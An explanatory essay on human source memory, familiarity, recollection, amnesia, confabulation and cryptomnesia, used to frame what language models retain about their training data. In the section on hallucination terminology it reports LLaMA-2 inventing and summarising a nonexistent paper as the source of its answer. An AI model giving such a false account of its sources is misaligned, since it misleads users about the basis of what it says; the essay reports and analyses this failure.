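# Source memory, familiarity and recollection as models of what a language model knows about its training data

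## What it means to remember a fact without its source

In the psychology of memory, *source memory* is memory for where, when, how or from whom a person learned something. People often forget the source but remember what they learned. Someone may know that an octopus has three hearts but have no idea whether she heard it from a teacher, a television programme or somewhere else. Her knowledge of the fact is an example of *item memory*, which covers both remembering some content and remembering that one has encountered something before. Most people lose sources in this way without noticing. In some patients with brain damage the loss is severe and is called *source amnesia*.

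Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar question. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text, and a model will answer if a user asks whether it has read a particular novel. The possible basis for that answer depends on what the model retains from training. Psychologists have spent decades studying which kinds of memory survive when others are lost, so their vocabulary comes first.

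### Familiarity, recollection and Tulving's distinction

Laboratory tests measure item memory and source memory separately. In an item test, people study a list of words or pictures and later judge which items in a mixed set are old and which are new. In a source test, they identify details such as which of two lists a word came from or what colour it had, as Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell explain in *Recognition Memory*. According to Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, people can recognise an item from a fairly undifferentiated memory but need more complete information to name its source.

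Suppose the woman with the octopus fact opens a magazine, and a paragraph strikes her as something she has read before. If that is all she has, psychologists speak of *familiarity*: a graded sense of having met something, without details of the occasion. If she also remembers reading it in a dentist's waiting room last winter, she has *recollection*, the retrieval of such details. Yonelinas and colleagues add a qualification that matters a good deal for machines. Knowing that the animal in front of you is a dog is not familiarity in the technical sense, which concerns having met this particular dog. By the same reasoning, a paragraph full of stock phrases might feel familiar to a reader who has never seen it. (Researchers disagree about whether familiarity and recollection are separate processes or weaker and stronger degrees of one kind of memory. The words are useful either way.)

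Johnson and Mitchell argue in *Source Monitoring* that a memory typically includes no tag naming its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's content. Source monitoring is their term for this process. Many sights and sounds in a memory suggest that the event really happened, while a memory without such details may seem like general knowledge.

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a distinction between *episodic memory*, which holds events from one's own past with their places and times, and *semantic memory*, which holds knowledge of words, facts and rules. Schacter and Tulving (1982), in *Memory, Amnesia, and the Episodic/Semantic Distinction*, give the example of a person who knows that Caesar crossed the Rubicon in 49 BC. This knowledge includes the date of the crossing but not the date on which the person learned about it. Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective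 on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, write that on Tulving's original account semantic memory contains no record of how its content got there.

Schacter and Tulving also remark, in brackets, that computers could have semantic memories but not episodic ones, because episodic memory, as they define it, requires an organism that is aware of its own identity and its continuity through time. *Episodic Memory* (Tulving, 2002) makes this awareness more central still and treats remembering an event as re-experiencing it. Whether a machine could do that is a question about consciousness, which tests of recall are unlikely to settle. Source memory does not require re-experiencing, just as a library's loan ledger can hold the borrower and date of every loan without having experienced any of them. One can therefore ask whether a language model holds any record of where and when it learned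 something without settling whether it meets Tulving's condition.

### How a language model learns from a text

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and a program that uses them to turn text into predictions. The program first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words (about 3.5 characters each for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*). Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guesses are more or less random. Training compares each guess with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time.

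In symbols, let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the tokens of a document. The *log-likelihood* that the model gives the document is

$$\log P(x;\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and each training step moves $\theta$ a little in the direction that raises this sum for the documents in hand. A higher log-likelihood means that the model finds the text less surprising.

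Each training document adjusts the same weights. A single step usually combines many passages, so a document doesn't get its own update, and later steps reinforce some of what earlier steps did and weaken the rest. The result is one set of numbers to which every document has contributed. The developer may well keep a list of the training files, but that list is not part of the model. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* likewise states that the model has no access to the data once training is over.

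A language model contains no file of its training text, but its weights can hold a passage well enough to regenerate it word for word. OpenAI is therefore only half right when it says that its models keep no copies of what they trained on and resemble a teacher who can explain ideas without reproducing the books she studied. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how often several models reproduce their training data, by giving each model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage it had trained on and counting how often it produced the remaining 50 exactly. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did so in 0.2% of attempts when the passage occurred once in the training data and 2.8% when it occurred ten times or more. For Comma, another open model, the rate rose from 0.9% to 48.5%, though only 26 passages fell into the most repeated group.

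Language models do recall some text verbatim, mostly text that is repeated in their training data. Repetition also makes the source harder to identify, because a passage found in ten places leaves no single encounter for a person or a model to remember.

### The weights and the context window

A model can also use text in its *context window*, which it can read directly while it answers. Anthropic compares the context window to a working memory and distinguishes it from training data. If a user pastes a newspaper article into a chat, or a search tool fetches a web page, that text enters the context window and the model can go back to any sentence of it. Text that appeared only in the training data is not there. A chatbot quoting a pasted article is like the woman with the magazine still open on her lap, who can point to the octopus paragraph without having to remember it.

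A language model's weights and context window do not seem to correspond neatly to semantic and episodic memory, because an article pasted into the window is already present and does not have to be recalled. *Memory in humans and deep language models* (Raccah, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar caution about older models with an added external store of text, saying that such arrangements do not map cleanly onto the kinds of memory that psychologists distinguish.

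In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models could tell if an answer came from a document or from their own knowledge. Each model saw a one-sentence document and a question, such as what the capital of France is. When the document said that the capital is Paris, the models answered "Paris" and named the document as their source. When the document was about snow melting on the hills, they gave the same answer and named their own knowledge. The researchers then altered the cache, which holds intermediate results that a model builds up as it processes a conversation and uses for every later token. Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache after the answer, but before the question about its source, never changed the source the models named. Replacing the part for the question and answer with the same part from a run with the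 other kind of document changed it every time, although the words of the question and answer were identical.

The reports therefore depended on a trace that the model left when it answered, and rereading the document played no visible part. This is a modest form of source memory. It is short-lived because the trace is stored in the conversation's cache, not in the weights. It is also coarse, because "knowledge" covers everything the model learned in training and doesn't identify which document was responsible. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave the expected report without intervention, and they do not claim that such reports are accurate in general.

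### Three questions that sound like one

Suppose a chatbot correctly states how many hearts an octopus has, and the user points to a particular encyclopedia article. Whether that article was in the training data is a question of what researchers call *training membership*. The question has a yes-or-no answer in the developer's files, and it resembles the old-or-new judgement in an item test.

Another question is which document the fact came from. Showing that the model trained on an article does not answer this, because the model may have learned the fact from hundreds of other pages. A common fact may have no single source document.

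One can also ask when the model learned the fact. The answer lies in the order of training steps and can't be read off the article's publication date, just as the date of an event in 49 BC is not the date of the history lesson about it.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, described language models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they learn in training, and tried to train a model to cite its sources. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people, with each fact in exactly one document, and gave every document an identifier made from the first letters of the surnames in it. They trained a model on these documents and their identifiers, then used some of the documents to train it further to answer a question and cite the identifier. They tested it with questions about the other documents.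 Its citations were reasonably good, although it helped to show the model each document several times with the sentences shuffled.

Khalifa and colleagues achieved this on a small, tidy corpus, and it worked because they had put the source into the text. The model learned that a certain string goes with certain facts, which is one more piece of content. A model can learn titles, bylines and dates from ordinary web pages in the same way. A person may know that a line comes from *Hamlet* without ever having opened the play. Knowledge *about* a document is easy to mistake for a memory of reading it, in people and perhaps more so in a model trained on so many book reviews.

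### Four routes to an answer

When a user asks "have you read this?", a model could arrive at its reply in at least four ways.

A chatbot asked whether a text was in its training data could draw on a familiarity signal somewhere in its network. Training raises the log-likelihood of the documents it uses, so the model should, on average, assign a higher probability to a text from the training data than to a comparable new one. But a bland and predictable text will also get a high probability, whether or not it was in the training data. A researcher with access to the probabilities may also find a signal that has no influence on what the chatbot says when asked.

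The model could also try to continue the text. A long exact continuation of distinctive prose is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but failure to produce one is very weak evidence that it was not. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports a test of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, on 965 documents from the final slice of its training data. Given half of each document, the model produced continuations that on average had little in common with the originals. The developers singled out 51 of the documents for inspection. Most were translations or computer code, and six were mathematical texts, whose formulaic wording makes a close match less surprising. One of the rest was an Estonian medical instruction text that appeared several times in the training data.

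A model can also use general knowledge to infer what was in its training data. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes datasets of trillions of tokens, some from copyrighted works. Anyone who knows this, including a model, can guess that a famous novel was probably in the data. The model will often be right, without using any trace of the novel.

Finally, the reply may be a learned habit. After the initial training on raw text, developers train a model further to behave as an assistant, partly on human rankings of sample answers. If the people ranking the answers preferred "Yes, I know that book", or a disclaimer about having no access to training data, the model will tend to give that answer whether or not the book was in the data.

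Only the familiarity signal and the attempted continuation draw on memory of the text itself. If a developer left the famous novel out of the training data, a reply that came from inference or habit would be the same.

The proposal to test is that a trained network may have familiarity with a text, and even recall it word for word, without any record of where or when it learned the text. Such recall does not fit neatly under either familiarity or recollection, because it includes the full content but not the context in which the network learned it. The proposal would be weakened if a network could identify which document taught it a fact, or at what stage of training, when the text itself contained no label giving that information.

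## Amnesic patients who learned new facts but not where they came from

Some people with amnesia can remember what a text said without remembering that they encountered it. Their brain damage makes it very hard for them to learn new things, although their intelligence and their memory for the last few seconds may be close to normal. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient to whom he had read a story. When he questioned her a few minutes later, she could sometimes give details of it, but she flatly denied that anyone had read her a story. She thought the details were just an idea that had passed through her mind.

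Anecdotes like this are hard to interpret because healthy people forget sources too. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) cites an experiment in which students saw photographs of faces in two different rooms. Two days later, the students picked out the faces they had seen 96% of the time but named the right room only 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Presumably they still knew they had seen each face in one of the rooms, whereas Claparède's patient didn't know there had been a story at all.

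Schacter and colleagues call the students' error *source forgetting* and reserve *source amnesia* for a failure like the patient's. They also point out that each of the earlier tests allowed only one of these errors. Claparède was the only possible source in his test, so his patient could not name the wrong reader, and the students had to choose between two rooms, so they could not answer "neither".

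### The invented facts

In their own experiment, patients could make both errors. Two experimenters sat at opposite ends of a table and told eight patients with severe memory disorders made-up facts such as "Bob Hope's father was a fireman", which nobody could have learned anywhere else. The disorders came from early Alzheimer's disease, head injury, encephalitis and other causes. After one or four other questions, one of the experimenters asked about Bob Hope's father again. A patient who answered "fireman" then had to say how she knew. The researchers also mixed in real questions, such as what Al Capone did, so that school or a newspaper would sometimes be a reasonable answer.

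For comparison, 24 students heard a longer list of such facts and took the test either 20 minutes or a week later. The week's delay tested whether source amnesia simply results from weak enough memory. If it does, students whose memory for the facts had fallen to the patients' level should show it too. After a week, the students recalled about as many facts as the patients had after seconds or minutes. The last three columns of the table give shares of the facts that people recalled.

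| | Facts recalled | Named the right experimenter | Named the wrong experimenter | Named neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, within minutes | 30% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Students, after 20 minutes | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, after a week | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

Students tested after a week often confused the two experimenters. When patients named one of the experimenters, they picked the right one about as often as these students did (61% against 64%). But the students rarely forgot that a fact had come from one of the two, while patients forgot this for 39% of the facts they recalled. So weak memory might explain source forgetting (confusing the experimenters), but it doesn't seem to explain the patients' source amnesia (forgetting that either experimenter was the source). Schacter and colleagues concede that students might look more like the patients after months or years.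 They point out that hardly anyone remembers who first told them that George Washington was the first American president.

The patients recalled only 76 invented facts between them, so the 39% represents 30 answers, and individual patients ranged from 6% to 100%. The students were also younger and took a somewhat different test. The gap between 39% and 6% is probably too wide for these differences to explain fully, but the exact figures are unreliable.

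People without brain damage also make this kind of error. *Trajectories of hippocampal subregion development in the first years of life* reports that school-aged children in a similar test remembered, on average, half of a set of new facts, and the source of only 21% of those. Younger children more often credited a fact to a source outside the experiment.

### Storing a source and judging it

Some patients lost the source every time and others almost never did. To find out why, Schacter and colleagues looked at the patients' scores on two tests that are sensitive to damage in the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. One test has people sort cards by a rule that keeps changing, and the other has them say as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. Patients who did badly on these tests had more source amnesia (a correlation of 0.74), but the scores were not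 reliably related to how many facts they recalled. These results are only suggestive, because there were eight patients and the researchers thought of the analysis afterwards.

In 1987, Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire taught amnesic patients obscure but true facts and tested whether they remembered where they had learned them. Among patients whose memory for the facts was about equally poor, some made many source errors and others few, so the severity of the amnesia did not predict how many source errors a patient made. An earlier experiment of Squire's, described in Schacter's *Memory, amnesia, and frontal lobe dysfunction* (1987), had pointed the same way. People read sentences from two lists and later had to recognise the sentences and say which list each came from. Squire matched patients and controls on recognition by testing the controls after a longer delay. Patients with Korsakoff's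 syndrome, a memory disorder that follows long-term alcohol abuse and often involves frontal damage, still named the list less accurately than the controls, but patients whose amnesia came from electroconvulsive therapy did not.

In 1989 Jeri Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire studied people with frontal lesions who did not have amnesia. These patients recalled newly learned facts as well as healthy people did but made more errors about where they had learned them. This does not fit well with a 1984 result from Schacter and colleagues, who gave a version of their own task to four patients with frontal signs and no severe memory disorder. Those four recalled few facts but never credited one to an outside source. Some later studies of frontal patients have also found no particular difficulty with sources, and *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory* notes that the pattern depends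 on what kind of source the experimenter asks about.

Damage to the hippocampus and the cortex around it, deep in the temporal lobe, usually harms memory for both items and their sources. A common reading is that the hippocampal region is needed to store an event at all, while the frontal lobes help a person search what is stored and judge where it came from. According to *Control the source*, a source test should depend more on the frontal lobes because the person has to choose between competing sources, whereas in an old-or-new test the item itself is present and acts as a strong cue. The same reading fits the finding in *Frontal Lobes and Episodic Memory* that frontal patients usually recognise and recall random words normally but do poorly with stories and categorised lists, where using the material's organisation helps.

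The division is not so clear. Schacter and colleagues suggest that patients with signs of frontal lobe dysfunction may lack the mental resources to take in a fact and its context together. If so, their trouble begins during learning, and they have less information to use when they later judge where the fact came from.

An experiment by Felicia Huppert and Malcolm Piercy, which Schacter also describes, suggests how people make judgements when they have only the strength of a memory to go on. Huppert and Piercy showed people some pictures three times on one day and others once on the next day, then asked whether each picture had appeared "today" or "yesterday". Healthy people answered "today" for 68% of the pictures they had seen once that day and 9% of those they had seen three times the day before. Korsakoff patients answered "today" for 36% of both. Apparently, a picture seen often and a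 picture seen recently felt much the same to them. Any system with only a graded sense of familiarity would have this difficulty, however good its reasoning.

### Learning facts without remembering events

Most of the patients in these experiments had grown up with normal memories, but in 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people, Beth, Jon and Kate, who had not. All three had damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, which Beth suffered at birth, Jon at four and Kate at nine. They could not reliably recount what they had done that day, keep track of appointments or find their way around. Yet all of them went to ordinary schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were low-average to average. The condition is now called *developmental amnesia*.

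Vargha-Khadem and colleagues favoured the interpretation that the hippocampus is essential for remembering events, but that the cortex surrounding it can take in facts without much help. Squire and Stuart Zola disagreed, arguing that the three patients did have some memory for events, and that a little of it over many years of lessons might be enough to build up ordinary knowledge. A person with an average score might also have learned more with an undamaged brain. And a brain injured in early childhood may reorganise itself in ways that an adult brain cannot.

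Two men known as E.P. and G.P. developed severe amnesia as adults after herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. Both kept normal intelligence, but they learned almost nothing new about the world in the years that followed. This is strong evidence against the idea that the rest of the cortex can learn facts through repetition alone. It is weaker evidence against the proposal by Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues that facts are learned in the cortex next to the hippocampus, because the two men had lost most of that cortex too.

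What remains in dispute is whether Beth, Jon and Kate learned their facts *without* episodes or by way of faint ones. Both sides accept that a person can end up with a large store of facts and very little memory of the occasions on which they arrived. (Computer simulations that pair a fast-learning hippocampus with a slow-learning cortex build on the same division.)

### Confabulation, and when patients fill a gap

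A patient who cannot remember where she learned a fact may say so, or she may give a false account. Clinicians call the false account *confabulation* if she doesn't intend to deceive, and they usually distinguish two types. *Provoked confabulation* is an error a patient makes in response to a question or a memory test, such as adding a detail that wasn't in the story she was asked to retell. The neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman reported in 1987 that healthy people make similar errors when they retell a story after a long delay, and he took provoked confabulation to be a normal response to a weak memory.

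In *spontaneous confabulation*, which is rarer, the patient offers a false account unprompted and may act on it, for instance by trying to leave the hospital for a job he retired from years ago. Kopelman suspected that it requires frontal damage as well as amnesia.

In the 1984 experiment, patients invented sources less often than clinical reports had led Schacter and colleagues to expect. When patients recalled a fact and credited it to neither experimenter, they named a false source only 30% of the time. One woman who correctly recalled that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats (another fact the researchers had made up) said she had read it in a newspaper. The rest of the time, patients said they had guessed the answer or worked it out from what they knew of the person. These more modest replies were also wrong, since nobody could work out that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats. Under the definition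 used here, a false account of one's own reasons counts as confabulation, so the patients confabulated more often than the 30% suggests.

Patients seem a good deal more likely to invent an answer to fill a gap in memory when an ordinary explanation is readily available. For example, a patient could easily suppose that they read about a film star's allergy in a newspaper. Some patients who will invent an account of what they did yesterday readily answer "I don't know" to a general knowledge question. A plausible reason is that most people's days follow a routine that can stand in for the missing memory, while they have no similar basis for guessing an obscure fact.

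The patients answered every real question correctly and credited what they knew about Al Capone and Babe Ruth to sources such as school, television and newspapers. Schacter and colleagues rightly counted these replies as appropriate, but no one could check them, and the patients probably did not remember the actual lesson or broadcast. Healthy people also answer by working out where a person would normally learn such a thing.

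### Describing language-model errors as source amnesia

Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, proposed describing language models' confident falsehoods with six terms from psychology, including source amnesia and confabulation. They find the usual word, "hallucination", misleading because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. They make clear that they mean the six terms as metaphors.

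Their example of source amnesia is a conversation with LLaMA-2 7B, a small model released in 2023. They asked it to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead organic matter), which it did. When they then asked for a citation, it cited and summarized a paper that does not exist. Current models may behave differently, and a single conversation illustrates the behavior without measuring how common it is, but the example is still useful for testing the comparison.

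The model's output matches the human cases in two ways. The model described detritivores correctly but gave a false account of where the description came from, like the woman with Henry Fonda's cats. It also probably learned about detritivores from many passages that all adjusted the same weights. That is closer to how Beth, Jon and Kate picked up their knowledge over years of schooling than to how other patients heard about Bob Hope's father once. When someone asks a model for its source, it has no more access to the occasions of learning than the patients had.

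But a fact as common as this one may have no single source for a model to lose. Schacter and colleagues invented facts that had exactly one source, since otherwise they could not have told an error from a reasonable answer. LLaMA-2's situation was more like that of a patient asked how she knows about Al Capone, who could fairly reply, "I learned it at school." The model's mistake was to give a much more specific answer than its knowledge could support, and confabulation is the better word for that.

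Berberette and colleagues define confabulation as a confident but misleading output meant to satisfy the user's request, which covers almost any error. Their example is ChatGPT claiming that a paper on an image-recognition system left out a formula that the paper in fact contains. In the psychology of memory, a confabulation is a false account of one's own past or one's own reasons. That narrower sense is worth keeping because it includes an invented citation that a model offers as the basis for what it has just written, but excludes an arithmetic mistake.

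A deeper objection to calling any of this amnesia is that a language model may never have had a comparable memory to lose. While Claparède was reading a story to his patient, she could have told him so, but a few minutes later she couldn't. Training makes a passage more probable, but nothing in the procedure is designed to record that the model was trained on the passage, or when. On this view, the model resembles a person who never formed the memory, and "amnesia" suggests a loss that did not happen.

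The objection is a good one, but it separates patients from models less sharply than it first appears to. Some patients may also have failed to form a lasting record. Schacter and colleagues suggest this when they propose that a patient may not take in a fact together with its setting. Patients still differ from models in that they certainly experienced the event. Training may also leave traces of an occasion without anyone having designed it to. The objection shows that we shouldn't expect the training procedure to produce source memory, but it doesn't show that source memory is absent.

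Using the term "source amnesia" also requires a comparison that Berberette and colleagues do not make. Schacter stresses that memory for context is disproportionately poor only relative to memory for the items, which is why researchers match patients with controls. No language model with normal source memory exists to serve as the control. The nearest substitute is the same model with the document in its context window, where it can read the title.

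Berberette and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a process modelled on human source monitoring that would check where information came from. The frontal-lobe findings show that such a process would depend on both judgement and stored information about sources. Better judgement could help a model that had stored this information and used it badly, roughly as one might hope to help a frontal patient who still has the memory. It would not help a model whose weights hold only the fact. An invented citation is equally consistent with both cases, so telling them apart takes experiments in which researchers know exactly which documents a model learned from.

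## Borrowed ideas taken as original, and unknown names taken as famous

Claparède's patient took the details of a story for a thought that had passed through her own mind. People without brain damage sometimes do much the same. In 1892 a children's story, "The Frost King", was published under the name of Helen Keller, an eleven-year-old American girl who was deaf and blind. Readers noticed that it closely resembled "The Frost Fairies", a tale by Margaret Canby. Someone had read Canby's tale to Keller about four years earlier, and she had written it out again as her own invention. Keller said she had no memory of the tale.

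The publisher of "He's So Fine", an earlier hit by the Chiffons, sued George Harrison over the tune of "My Sweet Lord". In Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs (1976), a federal judge in New York found that Harrison had copied the song without meaning to, but held him liable because American copyright law doesn't excuse people who copy unknowingly.

*Cryptomnesia* is the error of recalling something one has met before and mistaking it for one's own new idea. The word comes from the psychiatrist Théodore Flournoy, who used it around 1900 for the forgotten memories he suspected were the source of a medium's messages from the spirit world.

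Stories like these can't prove that cryptomnesia happens, because Keller and Harrison both had reasons to deny copying, and two songwriters may write similar tunes by coincidence. An experiment can avoid both problems if the researchers know exactly what each person has heard and give nobody a reason to copy.

### Copying in groups of four

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy ran such an experiment in 1989. Four people sat together and took turns naming members of a category. According to a Southern Methodist University blog post, the categories were sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals, and each person contributed four examples to each. Afterwards everyone tried to write down the four examples they had contributed to each category (the *recall-own* task). Then they wrote four new examples for each category (the *generate-new* task), with instructions not to repeat anything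 that anyone in the group had said, including themselves.

The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the psychologist Ronald Kellogg's summary of the results. In the recall-own task, 75% of participants claimed at least one example that was someone else's. In the generate-new task, 70% offered at least one old example as new.

These figures sound worse than they are, because each person gave 16 answers in each task. Elliman (2009) reports in *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* that about 3% to 9% of answers were copied, depending on the task, with the highest rate in the generate-new task. If each of 16 answers had an independent 9% chance of being a copy, about 78% of people would copy at least once. The observed 70% is not far below that, which suggests that most people copied occasionally, rather than a few people copying often.

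Some overlap would occur without any memory, since two strangers asked for a four-legged animal may both think of a horse. Brown and Murphy therefore compared the rate of copying with the rate expected by chance, and Elliman reports that it was higher than chance in both tasks. It was also higher than chance in the original round, when people sometimes repeated an example that somebody had just given.

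Another sign that memory is involved is that nearly all the copied items came from other people, not from the participant's own earlier examples. Other people had supplied three quarters of the list, so some imbalance was inevitable, but their share of the copied items was larger than that. People generally remember what they produced themselves better than what they heard or read, which psychologists call the *generation effect*. A person is therefore more likely to notice that she has already said "horse" than that her neighbour has.

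Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) explain a weakness in the recall-own result in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*. Brown and Murphy required four answers per category, so someone who could remember only three of her own examples might fill the last line with one that she knew, or half knew, was her neighbour's. This would count as plagiarism in the results, although she had no false belief about whose example it was.

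Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre (2003), in *Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia*, later removed the quota, letting people give as many or as few answers as they liked, and asked how sure they were of each. People were less confident about copied answers than about correct ones, but they still rated a large proportion of the copied ones as highly certain. So forced answers may have inflated the original figures, but people also make the error without being forced to answer. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it either. Elliman describes a 2005 experiment in which participants could earn money by avoiding plagiarism, yet copying fell only slightly. Three quarters of the participants still claimed someone else's idea in the recall-own task, 92% offered an old idea as new, and nobody earned the reward.

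Copying doesn't require a group of people. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Richard Marsh and Gordon Bower had participants take turns with a computer "partner" to find words in puzzles. When the participants later tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones, they copied much more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

Hollins and colleagues tested whether people remember good ideas as their own out of vanity, by adding a task that earlier researchers had mostly left out. Participants took turns generating ideas in pairs and later tried to recall either their own ideas or their partner's. They made source errors in both directions, but they credited their own ideas to their partner more often than the reverse. Similarly, in earlier recognition tests, people who wrongly believed that a new item was old tended to credit it to somebody else, which psychologists call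 the "it-had-to-be-you" effect.

*Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism* describes a computer simulation in which participants write down whatever comes to mind most easily. That strategy alone could not reproduce the pattern of human answers. To do so, the simulated participants also needed some memory for the ideas they had generated themselves. So people in these experiments do have source memory, but it sometimes fails.

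### Sebastian Weisdorf becomes famous

Cryptomnesia is remembering an idea without noticing that it is old. The psychologist Larry Jacoby studied a nearly opposite error, taking an unknown name for a famous one. In 1989 he and several colleagues had people read a list of names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, after telling them that nobody on the list was famous. The participants then judged whether each name in a second list was famous. The second list mixed names from the first with new names, some of them famous.

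People who took the fame test right after reading Sebastian Weisdorf's name could confidently say that he was not famous. Those who took it 24 hours later were more likely to call him famous than if they had never seen his name.

Reading a name once makes it more familiar and leaves a memory of having read it on that particular list. Immediately afterwards, the name seems familiar to a person, but she recollects seeing it among the non-famous names and so judges it not famous. The recollection makes her better at rejecting a listed name such as Weisdorf than at rejecting an obscure name she has never seen, since she can't be sure that an unfamiliar person isn't famous somewhere.

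After a day she may no longer recollect the list, but some of the familiarity remains. She may explain it by fame, since that is what the test is about. The famous people in these experiments included minor celebrities such as the country comedian Minnie Pearl, whom many people know only as a name they have heard somewhere. Weisdorf now seems familiar in the same way. Taking familiarity as a sign of fame is a sensible rule, and it is right for most names outside a laboratory.

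Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, removed the recollection by distracting people while they read, instead of using a delay. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes their second experiment. Participants read 40 non-famous names aloud, some with full attention and others while also listening for a target in a stream of digits. Everyone then learned that all the names they had just read were non-famous.

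People who had read with full attention were less likely to call a listed name famous than a new non-famous name, while distracted readers were more likely to. This reversal is hard to explain if distraction only weakens memory. Weaker memory would make people worse at rejecting the listed names, but it wouldn't make those names seem *more* famous than names they had never seen. The distracted readers must have kept something from the reading that misled them.

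Buchli (2019), in *False fame effects emerge following an internal context shift*, found that participants mistook unknown names from a list for famous ones after a shift in their mental context, without a day's wait. The error disappeared when Buchli reinstated the original context. Presumably the memory of the list was still there, but participants had lacked the right cue to retrieve it.

Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse produced the same kind of mistake without a list of names. Their participants studied a list of words and then took an old-or-new test. A word appeared briefly before each test word, and on the critical trials the two words were the same. When the first word appeared for 16 or 50 milliseconds, too fast for people to notice, they were more likely to mistake a *lure* (a new word) for one they had studied. When it stayed for half a second, so that they saw it, they became better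 at rejecting lures. The first word made the test word easier to process in both cases, but only the people who saw it knew why and could discount that ease.

### Measuring recollection and familiarity in one test

These experiments show that familiarity can mislead people who lack recollection, but they don't show how much familiarity and recollection each contribute to a judgement. A person who correctly says "old" may have recollected the event, found the item familiar, or both. To separate the two, Jacoby (1991) compared a test in which they support the same answer with one in which they support opposite answers, a method he called *process dissociation*.

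In one experiment, people first read some words and solved anagrams to produce others. They then heard a separate set of words and repeated them aloud. In the *inclusion* version of the test that followed, they were told to say "old" to any word from either stage. In the *exclusion* version, they were told to say "old" only to words they had heard, and so had to reject the words they had read.

Consider a word that someone read in the first stage. Let $R$ be the probability that she recollects reading it, and $F$ the probability that it seems familiar enough for her to call it old. In the inclusion test she says "old" if she recollects the word, and also if she doesn't recollect it but finds it familiar. Assuming that $R$ and $F$ are independent, her probability of saying "old" is

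$$I = R + F(1-R) = R + F - RF.$$

In the exclusion test, recollecting that she read the word tells her to reject it. She wrongly says "old" only if the word is familiar and she does not recollect where she met it:

$$E = F(1-R).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $R = I - E$, and the second then gives $F = E/(1-R)$.

Suppose the woman read 100 words and says "old" to 70 of them in the inclusion test but to 30 in the exclusion test. Then $R = 0.70 - 0.30 = 0.40$ and $F = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50$. She recollects 40 of the words and finds 30 of the other 60 familiar. In the exclusion test, she mistakes those 30 for words she heard.

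Now suppose that she read the words while distracted, so that $R$ falls to 0.10 and $F$ stays at 0.50. She says "old" to 55 words in the inclusion test and to 45 in the exclusion test. Her errors in the exclusion test have risen by half, although the words are no more familiar. The fame test works the same way for the names on the list. A person who recollects reading Weisdorf's name there rejects him, but if she finds the name familiar without recollecting where she read it, she accepts him. She therefore makes more errors when recollection drops.

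In Jacoby's data, dividing people's attention greatly reduced the estimates of $R$ and left those of $F$ almost unchanged. Balota cites a review by Jacoby and colleagues of 20 studies that made similar comparisons, several of them between younger and older adults. On average, $R$ differed by 0.24 and $F$ by 0.002.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that recollection and familiarity are independent. If it is false, the equations can underestimate familiarity. Suppose that every word the woman recollects is also familiar to her, and that 50 of the 100 words are familiar. If she recollects 20, she says "old" to 50 words in the inclusion test and to 30 in the exclusion test. The equations then give the right value for $R$, but they give about 0.38 for $F$ instead of 0.50. If she recollects 40, the estimate of $F$ drops to 0.17, although the words are as familiar as before.

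Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman found that when people had longer to study the words, the estimate of recollection went up and the estimate of familiarity, surprisingly, went down. Jacoby replied that their instructions had encouraged people to think of a word and then check whether they recognised it, which would break the assumptions of the method. He got the same result with their instructions, but when his instructions discouraged the check, the results fitted the assumption that recollection and familiarity are independent. Curran and Hintzman also found that the two estimates were correlated, but later analyses suggested that averaging over people or words can create such a correlation by itself.

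The stable estimates of $F$ support Jacoby's view fairly well. If recollected words were always familiar, a drop of 0.24 in recollection should have changed the estimate of familiarity, but it hardly did. Still, treating either number as a direct measure of a mental process would be rash. For example, the method assumes that a person uses familiarity in the same way in both tests, but she might well become more cautious in the harder one.

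### Inferring where a memory came from

The *source monitoring framework*, which Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out in 1993, explains why people make such inferences. A memory carries no label naming its source, so people infer the source from the kinds of detail in it. A memory of something heard or seen tends to include sounds or sights, a place and a time, and may include a feeling. A memory of something the person thought up is more likely to include traces of the thinking, such as the effort it took.

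Most of these judgements are quick. If a memory comes with somebody's voice, the person concludes that somebody told her. When more depends on the answer, she can check slowly, asking whether she could have known it at the time or whether it fits with her other memories. This takes effort, and Hollins and colleagues note that people may check less carefully when the main task is demanding.

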